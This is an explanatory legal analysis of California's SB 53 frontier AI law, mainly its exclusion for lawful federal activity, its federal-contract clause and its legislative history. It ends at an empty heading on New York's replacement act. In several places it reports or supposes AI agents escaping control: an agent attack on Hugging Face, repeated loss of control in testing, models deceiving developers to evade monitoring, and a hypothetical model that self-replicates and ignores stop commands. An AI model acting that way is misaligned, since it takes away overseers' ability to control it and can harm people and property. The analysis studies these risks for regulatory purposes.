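# California SB 53's exclusion of lawful federal activity and the military use of frontier AI models

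## What does SB 53 require of AI developers?

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the largest AI models. It requires the companies that build those models to explain how they assess "catastrophic risk", such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and to disclose what they find. Several of these companies also sell their models to the US military and intelligence agencies, but the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". On its face, then, SB 53 does not require a developer to assess the dangers of a federal agency's lawful use of its model, even where the same danger from a private customer would count as catastrophic risk.

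Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States; New York and Illinois have since passed similar ones. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have created new liability for harms from AI, required developers to build in a way to shut down their models, and required cloud computing companies to check who their customers were (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025). After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach "very light-touch"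 in its September analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

### Scope

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning and any other later training. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties. Smaller ones must still produce a basic report on each model, report incidents, be truthful in any statements about catastrophic risk, and provide most of the whistleblower protections. These definitions do not depend on who a developer's customers are, so a developer that sells to the government is still covered, though a separate clause makes the act inapplicable where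 it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside estimates that only a few models had passed the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and they expected the other major laboratories to cross it soon. They also noted that computing power is only a proxy for danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek's models fell below the threshold, even though a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. To address such gaps, the act requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions, though the department cannot change them itself.

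### Catastrophic risk

Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the law defines more narrowly than its ordinary meaning. The definition is in section 22757.11(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code, and AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) gives the law's full text. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion.

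The harm must also come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

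These conditions exclude many harms. Ten thousand small frauds that together cost over $1 billion would probably not count, because each is a separate incident, although the act does not define "incident" and a court might treat a coordinated campaign as one. The list does not include help with a conventional bomb. A cyberattack does not fit the cyberattack category if a person closely supervises the model throughout, however much damage the attack does. But help with a nerve agent counts whether or not a person is in charge, and usually one will be.

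Three exclusions narrow the term further. One covers information that a model gives out if it is already public in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A chatbot repeating a recipe from a published textbook therefore does not count as a catastrophic risk, but a developer cannot cite a rival's chatbot as the public source. Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third, the federal-activity exclusion, covers lawful activity of the federal government.

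### The duties

A large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies once a model reaches them, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) against theft. The framework must also cover models that only the company's staff use, including the risk that such a model evades the company's oversight.

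Each developer decides what its framework says. The Assembly committee said the bill only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. The developer must also comply with its framework, but this binds it only to what it has chosen to promise. It can weaken those commitments later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It must review the framework at least once a year.

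A developer must publish the transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is for that party to develop or evaluate it. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses, and any restrictions on use that apply generally. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may include all this in a system card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a new model. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material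 they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A large frontier developer must also send the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The act exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, although earlier drafts would have made them public.

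Incident reports go to the same office. A frontier developer of any size has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must within 24 hours tell a suitable authority, which may be the police or a public safety agency. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
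- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model against its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke it, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. Under the act, a loss of control is reportable only if someone is hurt or the harm is catastrophic. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI that November. The state said the attack did not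 meet the reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

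The act also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

The act's whistleblower rules, which are in the state's Labor Code, protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal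 reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. The Labor Code repeats the definition of catastrophic risk, including the exclusion for lawful federal activity, but applies it to foundation models generally, so a protected complaint can concern a model below the computing threshold. An earlier draft also protected contractors, but the final act does not.

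### Enforcement

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one; an earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for a single violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no fine under the act for breaching their duties. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue separately. If the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

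Detecting violations is a harder problem. Before the final vote, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Hugging Face lawsuit gives that some support. One of its allegations is that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, and SB 53 penalises similar failures when the policy is part of a published framework. But the complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a nuisance provision of the Civil Code, not SB 53's penalty section.

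### Disclosure without licensing

SB 53 does not ban or license frontier models, and no official approves them before release. If a developer's tests show that a new model could give real help to someone making a nerve agent, SB 53 still allows the company to release it, provided that its framework allows the release and its transparency report summarises the finding honestly. Brookings describes this as a choice of transparency and disclosure over control or restrictions on capability. Moses (2026) writes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

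AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) adds that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and that legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules while those who wait may leave the public exposed. It proposes a law that produces evidence as a way out of this dilemma. Such a law works only if someone outside the companies can check the evidence, and the paper acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its capacity to do so.

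Two newer California laws set up a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors and a register of people who audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to make recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting.

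## What do SB 53's two federal carve-outs cover?

SB 53 has two main carve-outs for the federal government. The federal-activity exclusion removes certain risks from the definition of catastrophic risk. The federal-contract clause, section 5(d) of the bill, suspends the act's duties where they strictly conflict with a developer's federal contract. Section 5(e) adds that the act does not apply where federal law overrides it, which would be true without that provision.

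In the statutory text that AGORA reproduces, catastrophic risk "does not include a foreseeable and material risk from" three things, one of which is "Lawful activity of the federal government".

As of early December 2026, no court, agency or commentator appears to have published an interpretation of either carve-out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exclusion among several exemptions that lawmakers added to meet opponents' concerns. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) mentions neither carve-out in its nine-point description of the bill's effects. Law firms restated the exclusion for their clients without explaining it: Mayer Brown (2025) copied it word for word, Goodwin shortened it to "lawful federal government activity", and O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) put it in a list of exemptions. The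 commentary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the exclusion was new in the final amendments and quotes the federal-contract clause, but interprets neither. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no guidance on federal work. Any reading therefore has to start from the act's wording, with some help from court decisions about other laws.

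### Whose activity counts?

The act does not define "federal government", but the term ordinarily covers every federal agency and its employees when they act officially. The exclusion is not limited to defence or national security, so it applies to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as much as to the Army. It does not cover an official who uses a model to steal for personal gain, because that is not government activity.

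Contractors are harder to classify. Section 5(d) refers to a contract "between a federal government entity and a frontier developer", which treats the two as separate parties. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled in the blast, sued Fluor under South Carolina law for failing to supervise the man. The Court held, by six votes to three, that federal law did not bar the suit. It repeated an older ruling that companies supplying the government "do not perform governmental functions". It added that a suit like Hencely's could interfere with the federal interest in combat only if the contractor's conduct could reasonably count as the military's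 own. Fluor's alleged lapses could not, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised them.

*Hencely* concerns when federal law displaces state law, and a California court need not read SB 53 the same way, but its test gives sensible results here. If the Navy orders a contractor to run a particular cyber operation with a frontier model, the operation is the Navy's activity even though company staff carry it out. If the contractor uses the same model to design a product it hopes to sell to the Navy, the activity is the company's. The distinction matters in California, where a private company runs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory, under contract.

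When a developer is itself the contractor, training a government variant (a version of a model trained, configured or licensed for government customers) is normally still the developer's activity, even if an agency pays for it. If the developer removed a safeguard because the agency specified that it should, the developer could argue that at least that decision was the government's.

Whether National Guard activity counts as federal depends on who commands the unit. According to 2026 testimony to the Maryland General Assembly, Guard units usually answer to their state's governor until the President orders them to federal active duty, when they become part of the federal armed forces. California's Guard is part of the state's Military Department, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1354*. If a California Guard unit under the governor's command let a model attack a foreign hacking group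 unsupervised, the exclusion would not apply, because the activity would be the state's. The same operation would be federal if the President had already called the unit into federal service.

The exclusion also doesn't cover allied governments. The definition of catastrophic risk has no geographical limit, so deaths abroad count towards the 50-person threshold. A developer that sells to both British and American intelligence agencies would therefore have to consider the risks from unsupervised British cyber operations, but not from lawful American ones. It would have to separate the two even in a joint operation.

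### Lawful under which law?

The act does not specify which law determines whether an activity is lawful. Foreign law is unlikely to count, because spying and sabotage usually break the law of the country they target, and the exclusion would then do very little for intelligence agencies. California law is unlikely to count either, because a state generally cannot forbid what federal law authorises federal officers to do. That leaves federal law, including the Constitution, statutes and treaties. A strike that violated the Geneva Conventions could therefore fall outside the exclusion. It is less clear whether a breach of unwritten international law would also do so.

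A mistake does not necessarily make an operation unlawful. Under the law of war, an attack that kills civilians can be lawful if commanders reasonably believed the target was military, took feasible precautions and did not expect excessive civilian harm.

An official order does not make an operation lawful either. In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited *Little v. Barreme*, in which a navy captain had seized a Danish ship on the orders of the Secretary of the Navy. In 1804 the Court held the captain liable for damages because the orders went beyond what Congress had authorised, even though he had acted "with pure intention". A court could likewise find a federal use of AI unlawful long after everyone involved had treated it as lawful.

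SB 53 assigns no state office to rule in advance on whether a federal operation is lawful, so the developer has to judge that first. A court would consider the question only if the Attorney General sued for a penalty or an employee sued for retaliation. When the developer assesses a new model, a federal agency may not yet have decided how to use it, and the developer may never learn about classified uses. It can therefore realistically assess only kinds of activity, such as offensive cyber operations by an agency authorized to conduct them. Courts usually presume that officials act lawfully unless there is clear evidence otherwise, and a developer could reasonably start from the same presumption.

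Even so, the exclusion does not cover the risk that an agency will act unlawfully. If an inspector general had already found an agency using a model in operations that no statute allowed, further use of that kind would be foreseeable, and the developer could not rely on the exclusion to ignore that risk.

Employees have more room for error because the whistleblower rules require only "reasonable cause to believe" that the reported danger exists. An employee who reasonably but wrongly thought that a federal operation was unlawful should still be protected.

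### What is a risk "from" an activity?

The largest disagreement is over the word "from." On a narrow reading, the exclusion covers only harm that the lawful act itself causes, such as deaths from an attack an agency meant to carry out. On a broad reading, it covers any harm that arises while an agency is lawfully using the model, including harm from a malfunction.

Ordinary English allows the broad reading. Most people would count brake failure among the risks from driving, even though no driver intends it. The neighbouring exclusion for public information also supports this reading. Published information causes harm only when someone acts on it, so a risk "from" information must include harm that happens later and through other people. Lawmakers may also have wanted a broad exclusion to keep the state out of an agency's classified work, since a developer needs to know something about that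 work to assess how a model might malfunction on a classified network.

The narrow reading is supported first by the word "activity", which refers to what an agency does and so would not cover what a model does after escaping the agency's control. The definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", with no exception for users that are federal agencies. The act's opening findings also list malfunctions and loss of control among the dangers that led to the law. Under section 5(b), courts must construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes, and California courts tend to read exceptions to protective laws narrowly. The broad reading would also be oddly inconsistent, because the same malfunction in the same model would count toward catastrophic risk at a private bank but not at the Treasury.

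The narrow reading fits the act better, mainly because of section 5(b) and the reference to users, but a court could adopt either reading. The difference would often be small in practice. A developer that sells a model commercially must assess whether the model tends to evade control, and much of what it finds will also apply when the federal government uses the model. The two readings differ most over hazards that exist only in government use, for example in a variant with fewer safeguards or on a network that the developer cannot monitor.

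Harm with two causes is difficult to classify on either reading. The definition covers only risks to which a developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model contributes, so the exclusion must be able to apply even when the developer contributed to the risk, or it would never apply. But if a lawful cyber operation does far more damage than planned because the developer knowingly supplied a defective variant, the risk comes from the defect at least as much as from the operation, and the developer would have a weak claim to the exclusion.

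### What is there to exclude?

SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity matters only when a risk would otherwise meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. That definition requires enough harm and one of three listed kinds of conduct (help with weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or evading control). If a federal use of AI poses a risk that meets both requirements, the risk is still excluded if it comes from lawful federal activity.

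Many military uses do not meet the first step. If a model suggests targets for conventional bombing and an officer properly reviews each one, the model does none of the listed things, regardless of how many people die. A developer would have no duty under SB 53 to assess that risk even without the exclusion. The same is true of ordinary logistics and intelligence analysis. Lawmakers do not seem to have had weapons of this kind in mind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took its categories of AI risk from the *International AI Safety Report* and noted that the report does not address lethal autonomous weapons.

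The exclusion has a clearer effect on cyber operations that run without human supervision. The definition covers "a cyberattack" without requiring that the attack be illegal, so an agency's lawful attack on an enemy network could fall under it without the exclusion.

The exclusion's effect on unsupervised physical force is less certain. The act covers such conduct only if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft had "a human" committed it. A soldier who lawfully kills an enemy in battle does not commit murder, so the act may not cover a drone that does the same, even without the exclusion. But the act does not specify whether that human is a soldier, and a civilian who fired the same missile could well be guilty of murder. The exclusion makes it unnecessary to settle this question when the federal use of force is lawful.

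The exclusion also matters for weapons of mass destruction, because expert help in making or releasing one counts whether or not a person is supervising. A model that helps a federal laboratory design a nuclear warhead could therefore pass step one. Federal law bans biological and chemical weapons even for the military, but allows some protective research. The exclusion could cover a vaccine project that produces a dangerous pathogen, but not a secret programme to use that pathogen as a weapon. If the pathogen leaked from the laboratory, the narrow and broad readings would again lead to different results.

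Even if the exclusion is read narrowly and does not cover loss of control, it still has a purpose because it covers unsupervised attacks and weapons work.

### Five cases

The table applies the two steps to five hypothetical cases. In each, the foreseeable harm is above the act's threshold.

| Case | Step one: does it meet the ordinary definition? | Step two: does the exclusion remove it? |
|---|---|---|
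| Supervised strike on misidentified targets | No | The question does not arise |
| Unsupervised cyber operation | Yes | Yes, if the operation is lawful |
| Operation that a court later finds unlawful | Yes | No, although the developer may have had no way to know |
| Model evading control on a classified network | Yes | No on the narrow reading, yes on the broad one |
| Theft and criminal use of a government variant | Yes | No |

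In the strike, a model wrongly labels a crowded market as a weapons depot, an officer checks the recommendation and approves it, and a missile kills 60 people. The result depends on whether the officer's review was "meaningful", which the act does not define. An officer who approved hundreds of targets an hour, spending a few seconds on each, might not be providing meaningful oversight. Even then, the strike would have to resemble one of the listed crimes, and a killing based on an honest mistake is usually not murder.

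For the cyber operation, suppose an agency tells a model to disable an enemy's power grid and leaves it to choose its methods and carry out the attack alone. More than 50 people die when hospitals lose electricity. If commanders watched the attack and could stop it, it would probably fall outside the definition because the model would have human supervision. Without that supervision, the attack passes step one, and the exclusion applies if the operation is lawful. Whether the exclusion covers harm the agency did not intend is arguable. If the malware spread to a neutral country, the broad reading would still exclude the damage, but the narrow reading might not, especially if the agency had ordered the model to stay inside the enemy's network.

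In the third case, the attack is the same, but a court later rules that no statute authorised it. The activity was never lawful, so the exclusion never applied. The developer may still have complied with the act when it assessed the model, because its duty concerned foreseeable risks and it may have had good reason to think that the agency had the necessary authority. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident runs from the developer's discovery of it. The act does not make clear whether a developer that knew about the deaths, but not that the operation was unlawful, has discovered a reportable incident before the court rules.

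In the fourth case, an agency uses a model to maintain software on a classified network. The model copies itself to other machines, ignores commands to stop and destroys $2 billion worth of military equipment. Government property counts because the act's definition of property does not depend on who owns it. On the broad reading, the risk is excluded because the agency's maintenance work was lawful. On the narrow reading, the exclusion does not apply because the model was acting against the agency's instructions. The disagreement would matter less if the model had also hurt someone, because loss of control that causes death or bodily injury is a critical safety incident under a part of the definition that does not use the term "catastrophic risk".

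In the theft case, a criminal group steals the weights of a government variant from an agency's servers. The variant answers questions about chemical weapons that the commercial model refuses, and the group uses it to make a nerve agent that kills 60 people. The agency may have stored the weights lawfully, but the deaths result from the thieves' activity, which is neither lawful nor federal. Even under the broad reading, the exclusion would be hard to apply to this harm, because the agency was no longer using the stolen copy. If such a theft is a foreseeable and material risk, the developer has to take it into account.

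### The federal-contract clause

Section 5(d) makes the act inapplicable only "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a developer's federal contract. The clause is law, but it is uncodified. It appears in the bill as passed and not in any of the state's legal codes, including the Business and Professions Code, which contains most of SB 53's duties.

The exclusion removes a risk from the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which narrows every duty that uses the definition. Under the federal-contract clause, the risk still counts as catastrophic, and a duty is suspended only to the extent that carrying it out would breach the developer's contract.

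The act does not define "strictly conflicts", but the phrase most naturally means that the developer cannot obey both the act and the contract. In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court used two examples from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) to distinguish a real conflict from an inconvenience. In *Boyle*, a Marine pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that state law required the escape hatch to open inward. The federal contract required it to open outward, so the manufacturer could not comply with both. The Court contrasted this with a contract that specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its design. A state can require an added safety feature there, because the manufacturer can include it and still fulfill the contract.

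These examples come from a different area of law, but they suggest how a court might apply section 5(d). A contract that prohibited a disclosure required by SB 53 would strictly conflict with the act. A contract with no terms on testing or disclosure would not, even if compliance annoyed the agency or raised the developer's costs. If a contract allowed disclosure with the agency's permission, the developer would have a good argument for a conflict only if it had asked for permission and been refused.

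Suppose an agency buys a new government variant under a contract that forbids the developer to tell anyone outside the agency that it exists. Supplying the variant to the agency counts as deploying it, so SB 53 would normally require a transparency report on the developer's public website. Publishing the report would breach the contract, so section 5(d) suspends that duty. But the contract does not stop the developer from testing the variant as its frontier AI framework requires, or from keeping the results. The developer must still publish reports on its commercial models, and it could not falsely claim in public that it had published a risk assessment for every model it had deployed.

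The act's redaction rule will often prevent a conflict. If a contract makes only certain test results secret for national security reasons, the developer can redact those and publish the rest. The rule does not help in the example above, where even the existence of the variant is secret. It also applies only to published documents, and the act gives no similar permission to redact incident reports or the summaries of internal risks that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. Those submissions are confidential, but a contract may forbid giving the information to any state agency. Section 5(d) may therefore matter more for the confidential reports than for the public ones.

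A contract could also conflict with the developer's duty to follow its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework that every deployed model will refuse to help with biological weapons, and an agency's contract requires a variant without those refusals, the developer cannot meet both commitments. Section 5(d) would release it from the duty to keep the framework promise. An any-lawful-use term, which lets an agency use a model for every lawful purpose, would not necessarily create a conflict, because SB 53 does not itself restrict how customers use models.

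Section 5(d) refers to the whole act, so it also applies to the whistleblower rules. Those rules forbid contracts that prevent covered employees from making certain disclosures, but a federal contract may require the developer to impose such a restriction. The conflict might be only partial, because the rules protect disclosures to federal authorities as well as to the state's Attorney General. An agency that bars its contractor's staff from talking to California officials may still allow them to talk to a federal inspector general.

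The clause's main weakness is that the parties to the contract choose the terms that trigger it. Section 5(d) does not require a secrecy term to serve national security or to predate the act. Any federal agency could agree to such a term, and a developer that wanted to avoid disclosure could ask for one. The Attorney General might struggle to check whether a conflict exists, since the contract itself may be secret.

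The clause is also limited to contracts between a federal entity and a frontier developer. Some agencies may obtain a model through a cloud provider or another contractor, in which case their contract is with that intermediary. Section 5(d) does not seem to apply then unless the developer has also signed an agreement with the agency, even if the intermediary has passed on the same secrecy terms.

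The vetoed bill, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, had an earlier version of the clause with more explicit limits. Its requirements also did not apply where they would "strictly conflict" with a federal contract, but they explicitly still applied to any use outside the contract, even if a federal agency had already used or trained the same model. SB 53 has no such sentence, but its words "to the extent" probably have the same effect, so a developer could not use one secret contract to avoid reporting on a model that it also sells to the public.

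### Federal preemption

Under Section 5(e), SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (displaces) it. The clause adds little, because preemption follows from the US Constitution whether or not a state agrees to it. But together with the act's severability clause, it makes clear that if federal law overrides one part of SB 53, the rest survives.

Secrecy laws may be the most relevant federal laws for military and intelligence work. Federal criminal law forbids the unauthorised disclosure of many kinds of classified information. A developer that discovered a reportable incident on a classified system might be unable to lawfully describe it to state officials who lack security clearances. Federal law would then override SB 53, even if the developer's contract had no terms on disclosure.

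In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that only the Constitution or a valid statute can preempt state law. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, which The Markup covered in *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), is neither, so it cannot preempt SB 53 by itself.

SB 53 also lets a developer choose to follow federal incident-reporting standards instead of California's if the Office of Emergency Services has designated them. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses the federal standard need not report to California if that standard does not require it, but it violates SB 53 if it fails to meet the standard.

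Congress could go much further. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, two House members, one from each party, have proposed a federal law that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. If Congress passed it, a court would have to decide how much of SB 53 fits that description. The duty to publish a risk-management framework looks vulnerable, while the protection of employees from retaliation has a better chance of surviving.

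## Where did the exclusion come from, and do New York and Illinois have it?

The federal-activity exclusion entered SB 53 on 5 September 2025, eight days before the legislature's final vote. SB 1047 had already contained a version of the federal-contract clause in 2024. New York and Illinois later copied the exclusion but left out the contract clause. New York's governor signed two versions of the state's law, and only the second has the exclusion.

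### SB 1047

The central term in the California Legislature's *SB 1047* was "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction and other disasters that a model caused or materially enabled. The bill listed three exclusions from the term: information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, and harm that the developer's own conduct had not caused or enabled. SB 53 repeats the first two in similar words, but its exclusion for lawful federal activity has no counterpart in SB 1047's list.

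The bill dealt with federal customers only through its contract clause, which was narrower than SB 53's. SB 53's clause applies to the whole act, while the bill's clause applied only to the section on developers' main duties, such as safety protocols, testing, audits and incident reports. The bill's separate duties for cloud computing companies applied regardless of what a federal contract said.

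Some federal operations would have fallen outside critical harm anyway. The cyberattack heading covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect in California, so an attack on a foreign power grid would rarely qualify. But a lawful federal operation could arguably have fitted either of two broader headings, which covered crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight and "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

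The lack of an exclusion would also have mattered more in SB 1047 than in SB 53, because SB 1047 went beyond disclosure and barred a developer from using a model, or releasing it commercially, if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer with a military customer could have faced a ban on the sale, unless the ban strictly conflicted with the contract.

### SB 53 in July and September 2025

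SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the state Senate passed it in that form by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025. Wiener turned it into a transparency bill in July, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed a draft of the rewritten bill in its analysis of 16 July. The draft already included the federal-contract clause, as section 5(d), in nearly its current wording. But its definition of catastrophic risk had no exclusions, either for federal activity or for public information.

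The July definition was also broader in ways that would have affected military customers. It relied on a list of "dangerous capabilities", including the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so it covered a model that helped human hackers even if they directed every step. The harm could come from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, so a developer might have had to add up the damage from a months-long campaign. If a federal agency had used a frontier model to plan such a campaign, and the foreseeable harm had been large enough, the developer would have had to assess the risk.

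The September amendments merged the list of capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk and narrowed the definition. It no longer covered assistance with a cyberattack, though it still covered attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and all the harm now had to come from one incident. These changes removed most supervised hacking from the definition, whether the customer was public or private. The new exclusion then removed lawful federal activity from what remained, which was chiefly unsupervised attacks and work on weapons of mass destruction. The exclusion would have removed far more from the July definition.

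### Who asked for it?

The legislative analyses do not identify anyone who asked for the exclusion or give a reason specific to it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's only explanation was "opposition concerns", which it applied to a long list of September changes. The Assembly floor analysis repeated the list without that explanation.

The opponents' published arguments do not settle where the exclusion came from. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, wrote a joint letter about the amended bill. Their national security concern was that foreign adversaries or criminals might obtain the risk summaries that developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services. In the passages that the committee printed, they did not discuss federal agencies' use of models. Anthropic, the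 only frontier developer whose letter of support the committee printed, did not discuss it there either.

Lawmakers had little time to discuss the change. The committee held its hearing on 11 September and warned that some groups might not yet have updated their positions. The Assembly passed the bill the next day, 45 to 7, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 13 September, 29 to 8.

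The motive for the exclusion is a matter of guesswork. Lawmakers may have been cautious because the Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government directly. But SB 53 puts its duties on developers, not on the agencies that buy from them, so it did not need the exclusion to avoid direct regulation. More likely, the motive was practical: developers may not have wanted to describe a customer's lawful operations as a catastrophic risk in a public document, and lawmakers may not have wanted a state office to receive information about military or intelligence work.

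Nothing Newsom said when he vetoed SB 1047 implies the exclusion. In his veto message, he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in "regulating potential national security implications of this technology". But he was discussing the dangers of AI in general, and a governor could hold that view and still leave federal agencies' own operations to Congress.

### New York's first text

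New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. New York governors often sign a bill after agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it through a second bill. In this case, the second bill replaced almost all of the original. Hochul signed the second bill on 27 March 2026 as chapter 96 of that year's laws, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

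The first text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the term "critical harm" instead of "catastrophic risk". It defined this as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

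This text had no exclusion for federal activity and no federal-contract clause, but its other terms would have limited which federal operations it covered. It did not treat cyberattacks as a separate category, so an agency's unsupervised cyberattack counted only if the same conduct by a human would have broken New York's penal law. When a person's conduct came between the model and the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented it.

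The nearest thing to a federal exemption was in the definition of "deploy", which meant using a model or making it available to others, except for training, evaluation or "complying with federal or state laws". The last exception would have covered a developer that gave its model to a regulator because a federal statute required it. It might also have covered a compulsory order under the Defense Production Act, a federal law that lets the President require companies to accept defence contracts. It would not have covered ordinary sales, such as a voluntary sale to the Army, because the developer would have been performing a contract rather than complying with a law.

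Like SB 1047, the first version of New York's bill did more than require disclosure. It barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's Attorney General could at least have argued that a developer had no right to supply a federal laboratory with a model that could help it design a nuclear warhead.

### New York's replacement

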